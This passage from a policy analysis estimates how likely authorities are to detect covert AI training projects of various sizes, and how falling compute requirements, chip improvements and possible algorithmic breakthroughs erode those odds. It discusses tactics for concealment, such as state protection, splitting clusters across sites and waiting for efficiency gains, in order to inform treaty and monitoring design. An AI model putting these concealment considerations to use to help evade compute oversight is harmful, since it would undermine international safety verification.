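A team that values success as much as it fears the penalty will give up once the chance of detection reaches 50%, while one that values success nine times as much as it fears the penalty will give up only at 90%. Someone who expects a powerful model to decide a war, or who does not expect to be punished, may accept almost any risk of detection.

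### Estimates for the four sizes

The next table applies the combination rule to each size of project over two years. It assumes a private team, a government able and willing to stop it, and only the reporting duties in force in December 2026. Each range runs from a pessimistic to an optimistic estimate of the detector's chances.

| H100-equivalents | Through people | Through chip sales or rental | Through the site | Combined | Combined if a state protects the project |
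|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0–5% | 0–2% | 0–2% | 0–9% | 0–2% |
| 1,000 | 1–39% | 2–20% | 1–10% | 4–56% | 1–16% |
| 10,000 | 5–87% | 20–60% | 20–70% | 39–98% | 11–45% |
| 100,000 | 22–100% | 60–95% | 60–95% | 88–100% | 32–56% |

The column for people comes from the leak model, using a yearly leak rate between 0.025% and 1% per person. It assumes that half of all leaks convince an authority in time. The columns for chips and sites are judgments, because nobody has measured these chances. The last column assumes that a state's protection cuts every chance to a quarter of its value. That factor is also a guess, but it shows how much one act of concealment can change the result.

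The project with 100 H100-equivalents would probably escape detection. The weakest assumption behind this estimate is that its five or so members would be about as likely to talk as other people. Still, giving the authority new powers would change the estimate far more than using a more accurate leak rate would. If the chips were spread over six sites of the kind Parshall describes, 30,000 random visits a year would have an 83% chance of finding at least one site within two years. The chance would be 56% if inspectors recognized only half the clusters they visited.

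At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the range is too wide to be informative. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the leak rate and the assumption that 50 people would know about the project. With 20 people, the upper figure would fall from 56% to about 41%. A rule requiring cloud companies to report customers of this size would help more than any improvement in satellites.

A team with 10,000 H100-equivalents would more likely than not be found, unless the pessimistic figures are right. The weakest assumption is that satellites can recognize data centers of this size, because only one test supports it. Even if satellites recognize the building, somebody still has to doubt the owner's explanation of what it is for.

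That doubt matters even more at 100,000 H100-equivalents. A site drawing 150 MW would soon be noticed, and a private buyer would have to spend billions of dollars without attracting questions. But the site could look like any other large data center, so the high estimate of detection depends on an authority asking what each one is used for.

Past secret weapons programs give a rough check on the last column. Only one of the six came to light within two years, and it was the only private one. If the risk of exposure is constant, a median of 7.5 years to exposure implies a 17% chance of exposure within two years. That falls inside the range for a protected project with 10,000 H100-equivalents and well below the range for one with 100,000. A higher figure for the largest project is defensible because the chips come from few suppliers and the site is visible from space, but six cases are too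 few to confirm it.

### The estimates in AI 2040

The most detailed published estimates of what a state could hide are in *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario by the AI Futures Project. It describes Plan A, the group's recommendation for governments. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to monitor AI chips and slow AI development, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

Astral Codex Ten explains why the two governments might find 98.5% of existing chips. Most are in giant data centers, which are hard to hide, and investigators could trace the rest through sellers' customer records.

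The scenario's supplement on covert projects, as quoted by a reader, estimates that a competent Chinese effort that began diverting chips a year before the deal could obtain 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. This 80% interval assumes competent American enforcement. The scenario's own hidden project has about 0.25% (500,000 of 200 million H100-equivalents). The reader also cited a median of 1.5 million from the supplement, but one author replied that this figure does not yet allow for detection.

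Epoch AI estimates that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents have been smuggled to China. That is 1.4% to 8% of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips, if each of those counts as one H100. The low end of this estimate is as large as the high end of the supplement's, so the supplement's range depends on much better enforcement than the United States has managed so far. The comparison is imperfect, because smugglers had years to work and investigators documented many of the shipments.

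#### Why the hidden project would take over a decade

Readers argued most about speed. In the scenario, the pause begins in 2030, about a year before superintelligence would otherwise have arrived. One reader worked out that the hidden project would succeed only around 2044, and asked why it needed more than ten years to do one year of work. An author answered that progress depends heavily on computing power, and the hidden project has far less of it. About half of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents go to AI research, and the hidden project has about a 200th of that amount.

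If research speed were proportional to computing power, a year's work would take the hidden project 200 years. The 14 years in the reader's calculation are close to the square root of 200, so the scenario behaves roughly as if research speed rises with the square root of computing power, although its underlying model is more complicated. With 1.5 million H100-equivalents, the same rule gives about eight years. If speed rose only with the fourth root of computing power, 500,000 H100-equivalents would be enough to finish in under four years.

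Longer projects are much more likely to be detected. At the rate implied by the weapons record, an authority would find a 14-year project 73% of the time but a four-year project only 31%.

The same reader objected that the plan requires companies to publish their research, so the hidden project would learn almost everything the others discovered. The paper acknowledges this danger. It is one of the main reasons the plan calls for AI to improve mostly through additional computing power, which a hidden project cannot copy, while governments hold back new algorithms.

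Another reader asked what would stop the hidden project from rediscovering the forbidden methods by itself. One participant estimated that about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on having a lot of computing power, in which case a small project would have trouble rediscovering them. The estimate Scher cites, that about half of new methods need fewer than eight H100-equivalents, suggests it would have less trouble. Much of the disagreement about hidden projects is about which estimate is closer to the truth.

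#### Whether anyone would try

The AI Futures Project puts the chance that the hidden project both stays undetected and progresses fast enough below 10%, and concludes that the attempt would not be worthwhile. We can't infer the chance of detection from this figure alone. If the project had only a 15% chance of being fast enough, the combined chance would stay below 10% even if the chance of escaping detection were 60%.

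A reader objected that slowing America could be a goal in itself, so China might sign the agreement and cheat whether or not the hidden project succeeded. The objection doesn't change the 10% estimate, but it undermines the conclusion that nobody would try. If more governments cheat, a flag is also less likely to be a false alarm.

A different critic worried less about hidden projects and preferred a treaty that dismantled the factories making advanced chips. The critic doubted that any country other than the United States or China could hide 100,000 chips, and argued that both governments would be afraid of AI by then. The critic also argued that spies would have a better than 70% chance of uncovering a hidden project, which other states would then bomb. That estimate is close to what the weapons record implies for a 14-year project but too high for a short one. Another participant replied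 that each government would still gain power by secretly going further than the treaty allowed, however dangerous it thought AI was.

One author answered that 100,000 hidden chips would give little advantage under Plan A, because everyone else would have far more. If the world had destroyed its chip factories, the same 100,000 might be decisive. If negotiations dragged on until 2040, a hidden project could have improved its algorithms ten- or a hundredfold and be a few years from automating AI research. The author wasn't sure which plan would turn out better. A stricter treaty therefore requires detectors to be able to find smaller numbers of hidden chips.

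The authors also expect detection to improve. By 2040 in the scenario, governments are very confident that no hidden project exists, thanks to better lie detectors and methods for checking AI work without exposing secrets. One author thought governments would very likely find a project of that size even without this technology, but was less sure. Lie detectors are a weak basis for that confidence, since Scher lists today's as unproven. The AI Futures Project says its own team had different intuitions about covert projects and remains substantially uncertain.

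All these estimates count specialized AI chips and leave out ordinary computers. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that the Chinese government might just manage to enlist 5% to 10% of the world's computers in a project, but could not do so secretly. Plan A acknowledges that this could change if production of consumer hardware grew quickly. If production seemed on track to roughly double, the plan would have governments cap sales, require chips that cannot train AI, or both. It also warns that developers may eventually need only academic-grade hardware to train a dangerous model, which would make small clusters matter as much as large ones do now.

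## How falling computing needs change the estimate

The estimates for the four project sizes hold only for December 2026, because developers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with less compute. A capability that takes 10,000 H100-equivalents today may take 1,000 in a year or two, and an authority is much less likely to find the smaller project. How soon compute needs fall that far depends on the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, and researchers who have measured it disagree widely.

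### How researchers measure the gain

The simplest method is to choose a level of performance and compare how much compute developers needed to reach it in different years. Hernandez and Brown (2020) did this for AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. By 2019, developers could match AlexNet's performance with 97.7% less compute, according to Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. That is a 44-fold efficiency gain in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year.

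For language models, the most often quoted estimate, from Epoch AI in 2024, is that the pre-training compute a model needs to predict text equally well falls about threefold each year. Scher and Thiergart rely on this estimate, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) uses the same rate to project a 27-fold gain by the end of 2026.

Predicting text is only part of what makes a model useful, so Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured capability with test scores instead. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability scale. They then assumed that a model's capability equals k × ln(training compute) + b, where k is how much extra compute helps and b is the quality of the methods. To estimate k, they compared larger and smaller models within three generations of Meta's Llama, since models of one generation share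 the same methods. The average was 0.168. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which gives:

yearly gain = exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The result depends heavily on k. Llama 2 alone gives a fourfold gain and Llama 3.1 gives a twentyfold one, and the full range is from no gain to fiftyfold. Ho and colleagues got a ninefold gain when they looked at the models with the best methods for their compute instead of the most capable models. They left out distilled models, so these rates do not include the help a hidden team could get from training on a stronger model's answers.

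In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the published methods and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10^19 FLOP. Better data cut the compute needed 12-fold and better model designs cut it 3.7-fold, for a combined 44-fold reduction in six years, or about 1.9-fold a year. Their ten tests were fairly easy, and the runs were tiny compared with even the smallest hidden project.

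Kaplan wrote in a December 2026 article that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, though he still called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. His evidence comes from inside one company, so it shows what the best methods can do rather than what everyone can do.

Radar Digital reports a METR estimate that OpenAI's models have been getting better at predicting text four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. Progress on measures of what the models can do has not sped up nearly as much, and researchers don't agree on why. Anyone concerned with dangerous abilities should therefore give more weight to rates based on test scores than to rates based on text prediction.

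### From a yearly gain to a date

If the yearly gain stays constant, one formula gives the time until a capability needs fewer chips:

years = ln(ratio) ÷ ln(yearly gain)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the ratio is the number of chips needed now divided by the number needed later. The table starts from a capability that takes 10,000 H100-equivalents today.

| Yearly gain | What it measures | Years until 1,000 are enough | Until 100 | Until 16 |
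|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold | Small pre-training runs with public methods | 3.6 | 7.3 | 10.2 |
| 3-fold | Pre-training of language models | 2.1 | 4.2 | 5.9 |
| 6-fold | Test scores of the most capable models | 1.3 | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| 9-fold | Test scores of the most efficient models | 1.0 | 2.1 | 2.9 |

Ten thousand H100-equivalents is also roughly the smallest site that satellites can reliably recognize. An authority today has an estimated 39–98% chance of finding an unprotected private project of that size within two years. If computing needs fall threefold to sixfold a year, the number of chips needed for the same capability will drop to 1,000 between spring 2028 and early 2029, and to 100 between mid-2029 and early 2031. The estimated chance of finding the project within two years is 4–56% at 1,000 chips and 0–9% at 100. These figures assume that detection methods and reporting rules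 stay as they are.

The last column shows roughly when a well-funded university laboratory would have enough hardware, which Plan A warns could happen. At the two middle rates, a capability that takes 10,000 chips now would reach that point between mid-2030 and late 2032. The 16-chip limit in MIRI's draft treaty would then be too high, and lowering it much would require inspectors to search ordinary offices and homes.

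Falling computing needs also give a small team reason to wait. A project with 1,000 chips would need about eight years to perform 10^26 FLOP, the amount required with today's methods. If it started in 1.3 to 2.1 years, when 10^25 FLOP would achieve the same result, it would finish two to three years from now. The absence of small projects today is therefore weak evidence that nobody intends to start one.

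### Reasons to doubt the dates

The table assumes that a hidden team gets every improvement as soon as someone finds it. The best companies keep many of their methods secret, which is why Anthropic redacted so much of METR's report. Pilz, Heim and Brown also expect large companies to widen their lead with private methods. If it takes two years for a method to leak or for others to rediscover it, every date that depends on that method moves two years later.

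Some improvements also help large training runs much more than small ones. Davidson (2026) illustrates this with invented numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* In this example, mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each word, might cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 FLOP and by a factor of four in a run of 10^25 FLOP.

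Davidson suspects that companies' measurements of their progress include this effect. Suppose a company trains a new model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and last year's methods would have needed 10^26 to match it. The company would report a gain of about threefold. But if it had used the new methods at last year's scale of 10^25 FLOP, the result might have matched only 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP of the old methods, a gain of 2.5-fold. Davidson was writing about whether AI could rapidly improve itself without more chips, but the correction should be larger for a hidden team, because its runs may be ten or a hundred times smaller than the company's. If the gain were sixfold a year down to 1,000 chips and threefold below that, a capability that takes 10,000 chips today would need only 100 chips after 3.4 years, instead of the 2.6 years it would take if the gain stayed sixfold.

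The low rate that Patel and Han found in small runs fits this explanation, but it is weak support because they tested only pre-training and only public methods.

A hidden team could try to find the improvements itself, but research needs chips as well as people. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli 2026) models the speed of progress as proportional to research labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45. By this formula, a team with as many good researchers as a leading company but a hundredth of its research chips would progress at about an eighth of the speed. The exponents are assumptions, but most hidden teams would also have far fewer researchers, which would slow them further. A small team would therefore depend mostly on what others publish.

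Some of the newest abilities depend on compute that the table leaves out. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, describes models that keep improving when they use more compute on a task than they did in training. A team with 100 chips might be able to train such a model but not run it at its best.

Progress could also be faster than the table suggests. In early November, Anthropic said in a filing for its share sale that it might soon meet its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, defined as twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read METR's report as showing that Anthropic had already passed that threshold. According to IT之家, McCandlish also expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research, even if training runs do not grow much. If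 the pace of algorithmic gains doubled, from sixfold a year to sixfold every six months, a capability that needs 10,000 chips now would need 100 in 1.3 years.

METR attributed 80% of this acceleration to AI, but Tadepalli puts the share below half after accounting for the chips that Anthropic added for research. If Tadepalli is right, a hidden team could not get the same acceleration just by using good AI agents.

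### Bans and better chips

A ban on frontier research would slow the fall in computing needs. If researchers and research chips both fell to 10% of their earlier level, the upper end of Scher's guess, the formula that Tadepalli uses would put progress at a tenth of its former speed. A sixfold yearly gain would become a 1.2-fold one, and a capability that needs 10,000 chips would take 13 years to need only 1,000, instead of 1.3. If the yearly gain before the ban were threefold, it would take 21 years. The real delay would probably be shorter, since researchers could still test many ideas on a few chips without inspectors noticing.

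A research ban would not stop chips from improving. As they improve, a project can get the same number of H100-equivalents from fewer physical chips, with less power and at lower cost. The leading chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year, so the power needed for 10,000 H100-equivalents would fall from 15 MW to 1.5 MW in about seven years even if algorithms did not improve. Cost falls more slowly. At the rate of 1.3-fold a year that Scher and Thiergart cite, the price of a given amount of compute would take almost nine years to fall tenfold.

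Even with research slowed to a tenth of its speed, the two trends together would cut the power needed for a given capability tenfold in about five years. Without a ban, the same drop would take 1.1 to 1.6 years. To keep hidden sites detectable for decades, a treaty would have to control new chips as well as research.

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that falling computing needs weaken chip tracking less than they weaken searches for buildings. Inspectors who track every new chip need to search only for older ones, and they would do best to search early, while a dangerous capability still takes a large cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that secret chip factories could become practical as the chips needed get simpler, but these factories would still be larger and easier to find than the data centers they supplied.

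### Passing a danger line and catching up

Cheaper chips and better algorithms help large companies as well as small teams. Pilz, Heim and Brown distinguish two effects of these improvements. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more people can reach it. For example, training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. The performance effect is that the same money buys a better model each year. The largest spenders therefore stay ahead, even as small teams reach levels that only the leaders could reach before.

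For harms that depend on a fixed level of ability, the access effect matters most. A model that can guide a beginner through making a biological weapon is dangerous even if better models exist. A hidden team could build such a model while years behind the leaders, and the table gives a rough idea of when.

The performance effect matters when the team has to beat a rival, as in a war, a financial market or a race to build superintelligence. Nesov, the LessWrong commenter, guessed that Anthropic's next large model will take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP to pre-train. The company has postponed that work until January 2027. A hidden project with 10,000 H100-equivalents could perform 10^26 FLOP in 290 days, a fifteenth as much. Even if it knew all of Anthropic's methods, it would need another 1.5 to 2.5 years of algorithmic progress to match the model, and Anthropic would have better models by then.

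Defenders can sometimes use this lead. Pilz, Heim and Brown suggest that a stronger model could find software flaws before a weaker one exploits them. They doubt this would work in biology, where attackers may have a large advantage.

They also expect dangerous abilities to appear first in the models of the largest spenders. A government that tested those models would get some warning. If a test found a dangerous ability in a model that took 10,000 chips to train, the government would have about 1.3 to 2.1 years before a team with 1,000 chips could train an equivalent one. It would have much less time if someone released a similar open-weight model, since the best of these are only months behind.

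If a ban on large training runs stopped the open projects, a hidden team would no longer have to keep up with their progress and might take the lead by continuing its work. An authority enforcing a ban would therefore have to worry about much weaker hidden projects than an authority regulating a competitive industry.

### Byrnes's argument for a sudden break

All these dates assume that the present kind of model improves gradually. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, expects someone to discover a different kind of AI that needs far less compute. Byrnes argues that large language models will never be able to carry out projects such as founding and growing a billion-dollar company without help. People can, so some learning method that makes this possible must exist. Byrnes thinks this method is fairly simple, because the instructions for building a brain fit in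 the human genome, and the cortex, the brain's outer layer, seems to learn in much the same way throughout.

Byrnes guesses that AI as capable as a person could be trained from scratch on something like one gaming graphics card, with a thousandth of the compute that developers used for language models in 2022. If GPT-4 is the benchmark, that is about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, which 16 H100s could perform in five weeks. Ordinary progress cuts the compute needed threefold to sixfold a year, so it would take five to eight years to get from 10^26 FLOP to that level.

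Tens of thousands of people or groups could then train such a system. Byrnes concludes that knowing where all the large data centers are and what they are running would help only slightly. Watching people might not help much either, because Byrnes expects the work from the first impressive results to superintelligence to take at most about 30 person-years. Even at the leak model's highest rate of 1% per person per year, the chance of a leak during that work would be only 26%.

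In the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, one reader objected that several alternatives to the transformer, the standard design for language models, match it without clearly beating it. This suggests that most progress comes from scale. Another reader replied that the alternatives may share a limit because they all take the same general approach, which Byrnes expects someone to replace.

Another objection was that neuroscientists have long studied the brain without finding its core method, so there is little reason to expect anyone to find it within five or ten years. A reader answered that experiments on the right scale have only recently become affordable. By a rough estimate, a human brain performs about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in a lifetime. The reader put the cost of that much compute at about $200,000 and expected it to fall to around $30,000 within five years. A hundred H100s could perform this computation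 in about three months, and its size is below the 10^24 FLOP at which MIRI's draft ban begins.

Byrnes also had to explain why nobody had already found such a lucrative method, and one example was the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem that had gone unsolved despite a million-dollar prize. AI helped to prove it in November 2026. This is some evidence against Byrnes's prediction that language models would be no more than useful tools in the search for a new kind of AI. If AI systems do much of the searching, the companies with the most chips will probably find the new method before a small group does.

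There is no good way to put a probability on Byrnes's scenario. Byrnes gives only a loose guess of 5 to 25 years for human-level AI. The scenario should be kept apart from the estimates for the four sizes, because averaging it in would hide how checks on buildings and chip purchases would be almost useless if the scenario came true.

### Whether researchers should publish

Byrnes thinks the greatest danger comes from researchers who test new ideas on small models and publish the results and code online. But Byrnes also thinks governments are so unlikely to regulate this work that regulation isn't worth discussing.

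A critic of Plan A's requirement that companies publish their methods argued that researchers who share freely would probably discover and publish something efficient enough to make modest hardware dangerous. Most earlier advances, including the transformer developed at Google, spread through open publication. The critic wanted governments to treat AI research like nuclear weapons research, with security clearances and penalties for disclosure, and wanted the United States and China to place officials in each other's laboratories.

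One of the scenario's authors was open to restricting publication if there were enough political support, but thought that limiting what researchers can say would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks and companies' safety claims. Another participant pointed out that if American and Chinese officials both knew a very efficient method, either government could use it in secret. Restricting publication would therefore mainly hinder private teams and do little to stop governments, which would also have the most chips.

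Kaplan's figures have made the dispute more pressing. A reader who replied to backslashN concluded from them that hidden projects would be easier than Plan A assumes, so the pause could not last as long.

But complete secrecy about training compute and yearly efficiency gains would also make detection harder. McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind Claude, so an authority relying on their estimates would have been looking for larger clusters than a hidden team needed. Developers could instead report these figures to a regulator in confidence. The regulator could then lower its thresholds in time without helping hidden teams catch up.
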